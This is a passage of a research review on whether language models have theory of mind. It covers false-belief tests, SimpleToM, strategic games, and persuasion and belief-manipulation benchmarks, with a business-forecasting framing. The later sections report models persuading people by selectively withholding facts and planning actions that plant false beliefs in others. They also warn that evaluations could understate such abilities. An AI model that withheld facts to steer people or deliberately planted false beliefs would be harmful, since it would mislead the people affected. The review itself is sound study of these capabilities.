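| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | – | 27% |
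| She looks and visualises what is inside | – | 56% |

Explaining transparency didn't help at all. Saying that Anna looks at the container helped somewhat, and saying that she recognises what is inside brought GPT-4 to about the level Kosinski had reported for the ordinary stories. The last two rows rule out simpler explanations. An extra sentence puts more distance between the label and the question, and a word like "visualises" draws attention to Anna's mind, but neither change helped nearly as much. (OpenAI had withdrawn that version of GPT-3.5 by then, so these rows have results for GPT-4 only.)

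Pi and colleagues conclude that the models do something more sophisticated than pattern matching but less robust than human theory of mind. The wording that worked best is no more similar to Kosinski's stories than the wordings that failed, so similarity to familiar text can't explain the improvement.

Keller and Eisenmann interpret the result more generously. They think many of the errors come from gaps in the models' knowledge of the world, since a system that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag, and that the models may represent beliefs perfectly well. However, the models did no better when told outright that anyone can see inside the bag. They did better when told that Anna recognises the ice cream, which comes close to telling them what she believes. Pi and colleagues themselves point out that inferring that she recognises it from the fact that she looks is arguably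 a crucial part of theory of mind. GPT-4 could reason fairly well from Anna's knowledge to her tastes, but had trouble working out what she knew.

### How much can text alone explain?

Companies such as OpenAI don't disclose their models' training data, which makes contamination almost impossible to detect from outside. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) instead tested 41 models from five families, all with publicly available weights. They wanted to know how much of people's false-belief reasoning a learner could pick up from patterns in text. Their stories came from a 2023 study that had used entirely new material.

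In each story, a character such as John puts a book in a box, and someone moves it to a basket, either in front of him or while he is away. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "John thinks the book is in the". Trott and colleagues used 12 stories in 16 versions each. They varied which place the text mentioned first and which it mentioned last, and they mentioned each place twice in every version, so a solver couldn't succeed by picking the place mentioned most often or most recently.

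They scored each answer by its log odds:

log odds = ln P(first location) − ln P(new location)

If a model gives "box" a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.3, the log odds are ln 2, or about 0.69. A positive number is correct if John was away and incorrect if he watched the move.

In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on whether John had seen the move, always in the right direction. A model can show this difference without answering correctly in both cases. If its log odds fall from 2 to 1 when John is present, for example, it still gives the box the higher probability both times. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above guessing. The best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for the 613 people in the earlier study.

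Larger models did better, by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. If that trend continued, a model ten times the size of the best one would roughly match people. But the best one, with 13 billion parameters, beat others more than twice its size, so size predicts performance only loosely even within the range tested.

Trott and colleagues found that text patterns don't fully explain human answers. For every model, knowing whether John saw the move helped predict people's answers even after accounting for the model's log odds. Even the best model's log odds accounted for only 26% of the variation in people's answers from one passage to another. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the final sentence said "John thinks" than when it said "John looks for", and the size of this effect in people was well within the range found in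 the models. Text patterns could therefore explain this bias in people, although they don't explain the main ability.

### A test for a theory

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) define a theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. The model does not have to resemble the human one, but it should be coherent, abstract and consistent. A coherent model combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically, and an abstract one works the same way in different settings. In a consistent model, predictions of what people will do agree with inferences about why they did it.

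They tested coherence with a simple world. Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. He believes each container holds apples, oranges or both, and he likes at least one of these fruits. GPT-4o has to predict which container he opens. He should choose the box unless he thinks it holds only a fruit he dislikes and the basket holds one he likes. This happens in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so always answering "box" would be right 85% of the time. But GPT-4o's answers agreed more closely with a rule that uses beliefs, desires and distance than with this shortcut or any of the other simpler rules.

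To test for abstractness, Muchovej and colleagues moved the same problem to a film festival. Action and romance films replace apples and oranges. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and each lasts two hours. Every situation with fruit has an exact counterpart with films, so a system with an abstract theory should treat the two alike. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48. When it had to infer mental states from the character's actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires, and 0.39 for both at once.

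The consistency test compares a model with itself. Suppose Jason believes that the box holds only apples and the basket only oranges, and he walks over to the basket. A model might infer that he likes apples. If the same model, told that he likes apples, predicts that he will open the box, then its explanation of his walk implies that he would not have taken it. Muchovej and colleagues' lenient measure requires only that the inferred mental state, fed back into the model, leads it to predict the action. Their strict measure uses Bayes' rule:

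P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) × P(m)

Here m is the mental state to infer, a is the action, and n stands for the other mental states. For example, suppose the model predicts that Jason crosses the room with probability 0.9 if he dislikes apples and 0.1 if he likes them. If it initially gives the two possibilities equal probability, seeing him cross should raise the probability that he dislikes apples to 0.9.

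GPT-4o fell short on both measures in both settings. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions are unrelated to its inferences. The lenient measure doesn't support such a strong claim, because a model's predictions can fall short of perfect agreement with its inferences and still match them most of the time.

They also give no figures for how well people's answers carry over from fruit to films. People's predictions might shift too, since waiting 85 minutes is not obviously the same kind of nuisance as walking 50 steps. Without a human comparison, it's hard to know how bad 0.48 is. The results are also older than their date suggests. The team ran the tests in November 2024 on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the study had already circulated in a workshop volume as *Large Language Models Lack Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2025). They tested no other model, though they expect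 others to do similarly.

### Matching behaviour and matching computation

Hu and colleagues think much of this dispute comes from people meaning different things by "having" theory of mind. Some mean only that a model gives the same answers as people. Others mean that it also reaches those answers by the same computation, or even that this computation is a theory of how mental states cause actions. Most of the positive evidence is about answers, while most of the negative evidence is meant to reveal the computation, so both sides may be right about what they measured.

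On his side of the dilemma, Kosinski argues from answers. If a test is good enough to credit a six-year-old with theory of mind, a machine that does equally well deserves the same credit. We judge one another in much the same way, since we can see what other people say and do but not the computations behind it.

Ullman replies that we share a good deal with other people besides their answers. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's paper. Researchers who study animals have long tried to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, before crediting an animal with theory of mind. Kosinski's controls exclude some simple heuristics, and Pang and colleagues want controls that rule out associative learning too. They admit that a general preference for "lower" explanations may lack justification,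 but consider overlooking such explanations just as problematic.

Muchovej and colleagues care about the computation, but they would accept one quite unlike ours if it works as a theory, so they don't fit neatly on either side. Their standard may be the most useful one for forecasting, because a forecaster doesn't need to think like a person as long as its predictions remain coherent when the setting changes.

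Other researchers doubt that altered stories cleanly measure theory of mind. An alteration adds other demands, such as knowing that people can see through transparent plastic, and Hu and colleagues warn that this can turn the test into one of general reasoning. The human failures in Strachan and colleagues' study support this concern. Pi and colleagues' results partly support it, but the step that mattered most in their study was about Anna's mind.

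*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) notes that almost all of these arguments rest on behaviour. A few researchers have looked inside the models. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, as the models processed false-belief stories. The classifiers could identify both what the character believed and what was true. The models evidently kept the two apart, which a solver that repeats labels would not need to do. However, a classifier can find information that a model never uses, so this doesn't show that the separate record of beliefs produced the answers.

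Together, the results suggest that models of the GPT-4 generation had some real capacity to track beliefs, but that it was unreliable outside familiar formats. It is much less clear whether this still holds, because the models that made errors on the altered stories date from 2022 and 2023, and capabilities have advanced a great deal since then. A search found no scores for 2026 frontier models on Ullman's stories or on Muchovej and colleagues' consistency test, though some may exist. In their 2026 textbook, van Duijn and colleagues still call frontier models' performance brittle under simple format changes. Even a perfect score on the transparent bag story would now be hard to interpret, because Ullman published it in 2023 and newer models were very likely trained on it, together with explanations of why GPT-3.5 got it wrong.

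### Cues and unfamiliar countermeasures

However theory of mind is defined, a forecaster that relies on surface cues should fail most in new situations, and countermeasures are often new.

A made-up example shows how this could lead a test to rank two models in the wrong order for actual use, even if it measures both accurately. Model A gets 97% of ordinary cases right and 20% of cases in which the familiar cue is misleading. Model B gets 90% of both right. On a test where 5% of the items are misleading, A scores about 93% and B scores 90%. If 40% of the cases in actual use are misleading, A is right only about 66% of the time and B is still right 90% of the time. B does better whenever misleading cases make up more than about 9% of the total.

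The problem in the transparent-bag story also arises in business. In the earlier example, Ruth, who sets prices at the rival, knows nothing of the supermarket chain's confidential plan to cut the price of coffee. Suppose instead that both companies use the same printer, and that Ruth noticed the chain's new price labels there on Thursday. A model that assumes confidential plans stay secret will predict that the cut surprises her, even though she has had a week to prepare a response. GPT-4 did well in Pi and colleagues' stories once the text said that Anna recognised what she was looking at. The chain's planners have nobody to add a similar sentence about Ruth, and may have mentioned the printer only in passing.

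The kind of inconsistency that Muchovej and colleagues found could harm forecasts even in familiar situations. Predicting a rival's next move often means inferring its intentions from an earlier one. If Ruth's company hires a competition lawyer, a forecaster may reasonably infer that it plans to complain to the authority. But that inference is of little use if the same forecaster predicts that a company with such a plan will next quietly match the price.

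This argument has limits. Many countermeasures are routine, and a model that has read thousands of accounts of price wars may do well on the next ordinary one without any theory of mind. Ullman's alterations are also a particularly hard kind of novelty, because they keep the familiar cue but make it point to the wrong answer. Many new situations simply lack a familiar cue, and in those a model may do no worse than guessing, which would still score well above 20%.

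The drop in a model's score from ordinary to altered stories may be a better predictor of whether it will foresee countermeasures than its score on the ordinary stories, since most strong models score close to the maximum on those. Researchers could easily check this with newly written alterations, provided they gave people the same stories and measured the drop in their scores too.

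## Predicting what one person will do

Psychologists distinguish explicit theory of mind, which is saying what someone believes, from applied theory of mind, which is using that belief to predict or judge what the person does. Foreseeing a countermeasure requires both, but the Sally–Anne task hardly separates them because predicting behaviour from belief is so easy in that task.

### The mouldy crisps

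*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests separately whether a model can infer what a person knows, predict what she will do, and judge whether her behaviour is reasonable. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps in it at the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether paying would be reasonable. The correct answers are that she doesn't know about the mould, because she can't see into the can, that she will pay, and that paying is reasonable.

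The test has 1,147 such stories and 3,441 questions. The first sentence of each story gives a fact, and the second describes someone acting without knowing that fact. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "believes", so the reader has to use ordinary knowledge to infer what the person could have noticed. They cover ten kinds of situation, including second-hand sales, locked phones and events that customers don't see in service businesses.

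Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and Gu and colleagues kept about a third of them. They kept a story only if all three human annotators agreed that the person would probably not notice the fact, that one of the two possible actions was likely only if the person didn't know it, and that the other was likely only if the person did.

The ICLR 2026 version of the study has results for 21 models, some of which appear below. Each question has two options, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

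| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3% | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

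GPT-5 scored 34 points lower on the second question than on the first. So in at least 34% of the stories, it correctly answered that the person didn't know something but got the person's next action wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the large Llama model also scored above 95% on the awareness question and at least 30 points lower on the action question.

General progress in AI doesn't explain the differences between the models well. GPT-5 got the same behaviour score as Claude 3 Opus, which is about a year and a half older. The best result came from o1-preview, which produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but its successor o1 also does this and scored 25 points lower.

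Many of the behaviour and judgement scores are below 50%, so the errors can't come from guessing. GPT-3.5 predicted that people would act on the hidden fact in about 92% of the stories. Psychologists call this kind of error the curse of knowledge, where what we know distorts our estimate of what other people know. The wrong option is also often the more responsible one, such as reporting the mould, so some of the errors may come from models predicting what people ought to do. Chat models get a lot of training in giving answers that people approve of.

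GPT-5 doesn't make this error everywhere. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) used a false-belief task from a 2007 study of the curse of knowledge in adults, in which the answer is a probability for each container. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the correct container, where the character believed the object was, and 0% to the one that held it. GPT-4o was much less consistent and gave the correct container only 43% in one of the three conditions. GPT-5's behaviour score on SimpleToM shows that it still makes the error, even though its results in this familiar format would suggest otherwise.

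### How far to trust the gap

The awareness question has the same weakness as the faux pas test. The correct answer is "no" in every story, so a model that habitually answers "no" would score well. This may be why the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored 91.8% on awareness while a version three times its size scored 62.1%. Gu and colleagues deliberately used only stories about false beliefs, because when the person knows the truth, a solver can answer correctly by reasoning about either the person's beliefs or the facts. But some stories with informed characters would have exposed a habit of answering "no". Without them, part of the gap may come from awareness scores that are too high.

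The judgement scores are the hardest to interpret because "reasonable" could mean reasonable given what Mary knew or reasonable given the mould. A model that took it in the second sense would be wrong every time. Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings on three strong models, and no score rose above 30%. The low scores are therefore not due to one phrasing alone, although several of the new wordings still contained the word "reasonable".

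For a human comparison, they took 50 stories, five of each kind, and collected one crowdworker's answer to each of the 150 questions. People's accuracy fell much less from one type of question to the next than the models' did. With 50 answers to each type, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the comparison could miss a small drop in people's accuracy but not one as large as GPT-5's. Every story had already passed a filter requiring three people to agree about the behaviour, so high human scores are unsurprising. The filter also removed stories in which people disagreed about what someone would do next, and many real countermeasures probably resemble those stories.

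### Reminding the model of its own answer

Gu and colleagues then tried to close the gap by putting the awareness question and the model's own answer to it before the behaviour question. This raised the behaviour score from 49.5% to 82.8% for GPT-4o, from 58.2% to 89.5% for Llama-3.1-405B, and from 67.0% to 96.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-3.5's score rose only from 7.6% to 12.2%, but most of its awareness answers had been wrong, so most of its prompts included a misleading answer.

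Telling the models to think step by step helped less. GPT-4o reached 62.8%, and the Llama model didn't improve at all. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the heavy toolbox towards the community garden. The neighbour will probably offer to help. GPT-4o reasoned that because the toolbox contains a dangerous snake, the neighbour would care most about safety, keep his distance and call animal control. It didn't consider whether he knew about the snake.

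Adding the sentence "Think carefully about what each person is aware or not aware of" to the instruction brought all three models to between 87% and 93%. With both this sentence and the reminder, they averaged between 94% and 97% across the three types of question.

These results fit well with the fairly coherent predictions that GPT-4o made for Muchovej and colleagues, whose prompts spelled out what Jason believed and wanted. GPT-4o seems able to use a belief stated in the prompt, but often doesn't infer one unless asked. Gu and colleagues didn't try reminders on GPT-5 or the other reasoning models, so we can't tell from this study whether GPT-5's errors would disappear as easily.

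### Missing capacity or unused competence

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) offers two explanations for results like these. The model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action (missing capacity), or it may have the relevant social knowledge but not reliably apply it when simply asked the question (unused competence). The distinction affects the remedy, since unused competence might need only a better prompt. It also matters for safety evaluations, because a low score caused by unused competence could reassure people about a system that would do much better once a user, or the system itself, routinely listed who knows what first.

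In Saxena and colleagues' tests on SimpleToM, Llama-3.1-8B recognised mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Its average over all three types of question was 51.5%, which looks like guessing even though it combines a near-perfect score with very poor ones. A reminder raised behaviour prediction to 63.2%. Briefly retraining a small part of the model on one answered question about a similar story before each new item raised it to 37.1% without the reminder and 69.7% with it.

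Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1% and 38.5% for a version of the same Llama model, a gap of about 50 points rather than 70. They asked the model for the letter of its answer, whereas Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each option. This may explain part of the difference.

The rise from 28.9% to 63.2% counts against a simple version of the missing-capacity explanation, because a model that couldn't get from beliefs to actions should gain nothing from being told about a belief. But 63.2% is only 13 points better than guessing. If the reminder only stopped the model from assuming that everyone knows everything, and the model then guessed, that would account for 21 of the 34 points gained. The wrong option also often mentions the hidden fact, as "report the mouldy crisps" does, so a model that has just read that Mary doesn't know about the mould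 could reject that option just by matching words.

In Saxena and colleagues' view, recovery shows that ordinary questioning understates what a model can achieve, but it doesn't establish that the model already had all the necessary knowledge. The remaining errors don't prove an inherent inability either, since some other kind of help might remove them.

Showing the Llama model one answered behaviour question from a similar story raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. The model may have learned which kind of option to pick without learning why.

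The most discouraging result came from DynToM, a test by other researchers in which two characters' beliefs, emotions and intentions change over five scenes. Many questions are about how a mental state changes from one scene to another. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of the correct mental states for every scene, which should have removed most of the work of tracking them. Overall accuracy was still only 42.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B, 22.0% for the Llama model and 14.5% for GPT-oss-20B. Guessing would give about 14%. A reminder that works for a single moment in a supermarket may therefore not be enough when beliefs keep changing, as they would during a six-month price war.

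All three models are small (7 to 20 billion parameters), and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether larger ones behave the same way. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that larger models still have the gap but that reminders close more of it. The explanation that a model has the ability but doesn't use it therefore fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reached 96.9%, better than it fits the small Llama model.

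### Learning what drives a particular person

Nearly everybody who doesn't know about the mould will pay for the crisps, so a forecaster doesn't need to know anything else about Mary. But a competitor or an official has a history and particular motives, and a forecaster who can learn these from earlier decisions has an advantage. *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in language models with two games from cognitive science.

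In the Social Prediction Game, the forecaster predicts a player's choices over a series of rounds. The player's payoff depends on both her own choice and another person's. She acts on a stable motive, such as greed or risk aversion, which the forecaster can try to infer from her earlier choices. The following example uses invented payoffs. The first number in each pair is the player's payoff if the other person cooperates, and the second is her payoff if the other person competes.

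| Round | Payoffs if she cooperates | Payoffs if she competes | A greedy player | A risk-averse player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 or 0 | 9 or 3 | competes | competes |
| 2 | 9 or 0 | 6 or 3 | cooperates | competes |
| 3 | 6 or 3 | 9 or 0 | competes | cooperates |

The greedy player goes for the highest payoff, and the risk-averse player avoids the lowest. Both compete in round 1, so that round doesn't distinguish them. If the player competes again in round 2, she is probably risk-averse, and the forecaster can predict that she will cooperate in round 3. Somebody who only counted her past choices would expect her to compete a third time.

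In the Inspection Game, an employee works or shirks while an employer decides whether to inspect. The game can show whether a forecaster applies what it has learned about a player to a new situation. If the player from the example became the employee, and being caught shirking were the worst outcome for her, a forecaster that knew she was risk-averse would expect her to shirk less than a greedy player would. Sohail and colleagues found that people in this game also consider how their own choices will influence their opponent's, so motives alone don't determine what they do.

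The best models came close to human accuracy in the Social Prediction Game, but they didn't pick up the statistical patterns in a player's choices, and their accuracy did not improve over the rounds. In the Inspection Game, unlike people, they failed to recognise a player's motives or to apply what they had seen of the same player before. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the models may lack reasoning capabilities. The same pattern could also appear if the models were able to infer a motive but did not do so.

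Near-human accuracy without any learning suggests that the models relied on general knowledge of how people tend to choose in such games. That works well for predicting a stranger but badly for predicting an opponent with unusual motives, and the models wouldn't improve by watching that opponent for longer. The supermarket chain's planners presumably care less about how shops usually respond to a price cut than about whether this rival, which has twice backed down from a price war, will do so again.

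GPT-5 consistently predicted players' behaviour better than human forecasters did in a study by Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann. Both saw the messages that players had exchanged before three standard laboratory games and predicted what the players then did. The human forecasters had an incentive to be accurate. GPT-5's behaviour score of 64.4% on SimpleToM is therefore a poor guide to how well it predicts behaviour in general. In the study, GPT-5 did especially well when the players' interests were aligned and both sides could send messages. But people preparing a countermeasure usually have opposed interests, and often keep quiet about their plans or try to mislead.

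### From the awareness score to a prediction

Gu and colleagues' published scores allow a rough check of how well an explicit test predicts an applied one. Across the 21 models, awareness and behaviour correlate at about 0.71, mostly because weak models do badly at both. The four models below 80% on awareness all scored below 33% on behaviour. Among the ten models above 95% on awareness, the correlation is about −0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.73 to 0.50. Ten models with such similar awareness scores aren't enough to rule out a relationship. Still, their behaviour scores range from 49.5% to 84.1%, and their awareness scores don't indicate which models score high or low.

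A low score on a test of explicit theory of mind is thus some reason to doubt that a model can predict behaviour, at least without help. A high score is much weaker evidence that it can. Suppose a planner needs three predictions as simple as the one about Mary, each about a different person, and the errors are independent. Going by GPT-5's awareness score of 98.5%, the planner would expect all three to be right about 96% of the time. At GPT-5's actual behaviour score, they would all be right about 27% of the time. The coffee price forecast is also much harder than these predictions, which have only two options and an answer that three people had agreed on beforehand.

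The error matters more when the action is secret. SimpleToM contains only people who lack some piece of information, and a model that wrongly treats them as informed will predict that they respond sooner than they would. Before the chain announces its price cut, such a model might predict that Ruth is already preparing to match it, and the planners might abandon a plan that nobody had noticed. Once the cut is public, Ruth knows about it, so treating her as informed does no harm. SimpleToM is therefore more informative about forecasting responses to a covert action than to a public one, where the difficulty is predicting what well-informed people will do.

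## Acting on another's beliefs

A forecast of the rival's response helps the supermarket chain only if it affects the price the chain sets. People who expect a price war normally plan for one, but Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that we can't assume language models will act on their predictions in the same way. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to choose good actions in light of that behaviour. They consider most theory-of-mind benchmarks broken because these measure only the literal ability.

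### An opponent who always plays rock

Riemer and colleagues measure the literal ability by a loss, which is the distance between what the other agent does and what the model predicts:

literal loss = D(actual actions, predicted actions)

In their experiments, D is simply the percentage of wrong predictions. They measure the functional ability by regret, the number of points a player misses out on over T rounds:

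functional regret = Σ [r\*(t) − r(t)], for t = 1 to T

Here r(t) is what the player earns in round t, and r\*(t) is what it would have earned with the best response to this opponent.

The simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best response is paper, which earns 1 point a round. A player who ignores the opponent and picks each move a third of the time earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 point a round. For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple program that keeps a table of past moves and payoffs.

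| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |

Llama-2 70B predicted the move correctly 96.8% of the time. Acting on a wrong prediction leads to a tie or a loss, which scores 1.5 points less on average than a win. A player who always chose the best reply to Llama-2's predictions would therefore have averaged about 0.032 × 1.5 = 0.048 points a round less than a player who won every round. Llama-2 averaged 0.971 points less, a gap about 20 times as large and nearly as large as that of a player who chooses at random.

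Riemer and colleagues noticed that models like this chose the three moves about equally often. That is the game's Nash equilibrium, and it makes sense against an opponent who would exploit any pattern. But against an opponent who always plays rock, it wins only about a third of the rounds, when playing paper would win them all.

The 96.8% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model trained to continue text will predict another rock after a long run of rocks in the record of the game, whether or not it has any idea of an opponent. The table program has no such idea, and it predicted and played better than all the models above. Riemer and colleagues wouldn't see this as a problem, because they define functional theory of mind by its results and don't require an explicit theory of mind. But it limits what we can learn from the experiment, which shows that a model can predict moves well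 and still respond badly in a game where nobody's beliefs matter.

On SimpleToM, reminding a model of its own earlier answer closed much of the gap. This also helped in rock-paper-scissors, but a large gap remained. Mixtral lost 0.881 points a round when the researchers put each round to it as a question, instead of drawing its move from next-word probabilities as in the table. Seeing its own prediction first reduced the loss to 0.643, although 92% of these predictions were right and always playing the best reply to them would have lost only 0.119. Llama-3 70B lost 0.238 points a round even when the researchers told it what the opponent was about to play. Stressing in the prompt that it should maximise its reward reduced the loss to 0.153, still nearly twice the table program's regret. Riemer and colleagues think these models had trouble reasoning over the long record of the game.

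### Reasoning models and newer games

Llama-2 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models. The most advanced model in the study was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Against an opponent who always made the same move, it lost 0.074 points a round, about the same as the table program. Yet it predicted the move correctly only 63.7% of the time, and if it had acted on those predictions, it would have lost 0.544 points a round.

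A system can therefore predict moves well without playing well, or play well despite a low prediction score. This mismatch may come partly from how prediction is measured. Mixtral scored 96.7% when Riemer and colleagues read the probabilities it gave to each possible next move. When they asked it to reason step by step first, it scored 33.5%, about the same as guessing.

The DeepSeek model was much less reliable against partners who played tit for tat. One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. The model predicted 88.9% of its partner's moves but still lost 4.79 points a round, compared with 0.25 for the table program.

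Newer models are better at such games. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and two other models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots. They compared the results with those of 411 people who had played the same bots in an earlier study. Many of the bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten their opponent's last move. The strongest models won more often than people did, and against more complicated bots.

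Wang and colleagues, who all worked at Google, the maker of Gemini, also searched for short programs that reproduce the players' choices. The best simple program for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracks its opponent in more detail than the best one for people. They caution that such a program may not correspond to what causes the behaviour.

Better play doesn't show whether models now act on the beliefs they report. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined this in three classes of games with hidden information and found that the gap between stated beliefs and actions is smaller in frontier models but still present. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap mostly disappeared in games with two possible actions but reappeared in games with three.

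### Persuading a bot and persuading people

Planning theory of mind is the ability to choose a series of actions to change what another agent believes or does. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for this ability with a persuasion game. The persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular policy proposal out of three. The proposals differ in how they affect three things, for example the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

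To win, the persuader has to reveal some facts and withhold others. Suppose the target likes safety, speed and trust, and gives a proposal one point for each of these it increases and subtracts one for each it reduces. The persuader wants the target to choose A. The target knows that C increases trust, but not that A increases speed, that B increases both speed and trust, or that C reduces safety.

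| Proposal | Score at first | Score after the target learns about A's speed and C's safety | Score with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target initially prefers C, but two well-chosen facts make it prefer A. If the persuader also mentions B's advantages, the target chooses B. A persuader who reveals everything always loses, and one who reveals facts at random wins at most about 7.5% of the time.

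In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in others the persuader had to ask. In the first experiment, the target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing, and always chose the proposal that scored highest on the facts it had. In the second, people played the target with values the researchers assigned. In the third, people decided according to their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the persuader won.

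| Target | What the target knows and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

The human results against the bot come from a 2025 study by Moore and colleagues, which introduced the game and found that people played it significantly better than o1-preview, o3's predecessor. o3 had the same weakness and did no better than chance when the bot's knowledge and values were hidden. It asked fewer questions per game than people (4.7 against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5), so it probably often revealed facts that favoured the wrong proposal.

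With human targets, o3 won more often than human persuaders in every condition, but the difference was statistically significant only when the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. The 94% comes from only 18 games, because Moore and colleagues had to exclude over half of the games in the third experiment, mostly because the target's first choice didn't fit the values in the survey.

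In the hidden condition of the second experiment, o3 couldn't see what people knew or valued, yet it asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game while revealing 4.4 facts. It won 51% of these games. Moore and colleagues worked out what the rational bot would have chosen after the same conversations, and o3 would have won only 2%.

Judged by their assigned values, the human targets in the second experiment almost never did worse than the bot would have done, and in 19% of games they did better, so o3's results with people are not evidence that it tricked them into bad choices. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot stuck with its first choice, whereas a person might go along with the persuader because they had nothing to lose. People could also mention what they cared about without being asked, so o3 had less need to find out.

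Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning theory of mind. They suggest that it relies on learned associations between what people say and do, while humans also have a model of how beliefs and values cause choices. They acknowledge that o3 may have failed with the bot for other reasons, such as difficulty planning several steps ahead or talking to a partner who reveals so little. Its 65% in the revealed condition at least shows that it could use a description of what somebody believes and wants. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) found that the much newer GPT-5.4 also chose better moves in a game of hide-and-seek when given its opponent's true beliefs than when it had to infer them.

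Success at persuasion is poor evidence that a system can foresee countermeasures. A car salesman who gives every customer the same pitch may sell a lot of cars and still have no idea which customer will later sue him. However, a very persuasive system might have less need to foresee countermeasures if it could talk a regulator out of acting.

### Arranging what people see

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests planning theory of mind without persuasion by talking. The model receives a list of conditions that must hold at the end, including what certain characters believe, and has to meet them by moving people and objects. For example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room, while it is really in reception. The model can put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria,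 and then move the laptop to reception while she is away. This reverses the Sally–Anne task, because the model has to create a false belief instead of recognising one.

Harder tasks combine up to three such goals or concern what one character believes about another's beliefs. Slater and colleagues made 600 tasks by setting each of 120 combinations of goals in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception. Six models attempted all 600 tasks, and 40 people did 15 each.

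GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the human group. Its lead came entirely from the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. On those, it succeeded 79.5% of the time, compared with about 55% for people and 47.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next best model. On the other 160 tasks, people succeeded about 89% of the time and GPT-5 about 88%.

Slater and colleagues see it as a good sign for safety that all the models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. But GPT-5 scored only about 8 points lower on false beliefs than on true ones, compared with about 34 points lower for people, so this reassurance may not last as models improve.

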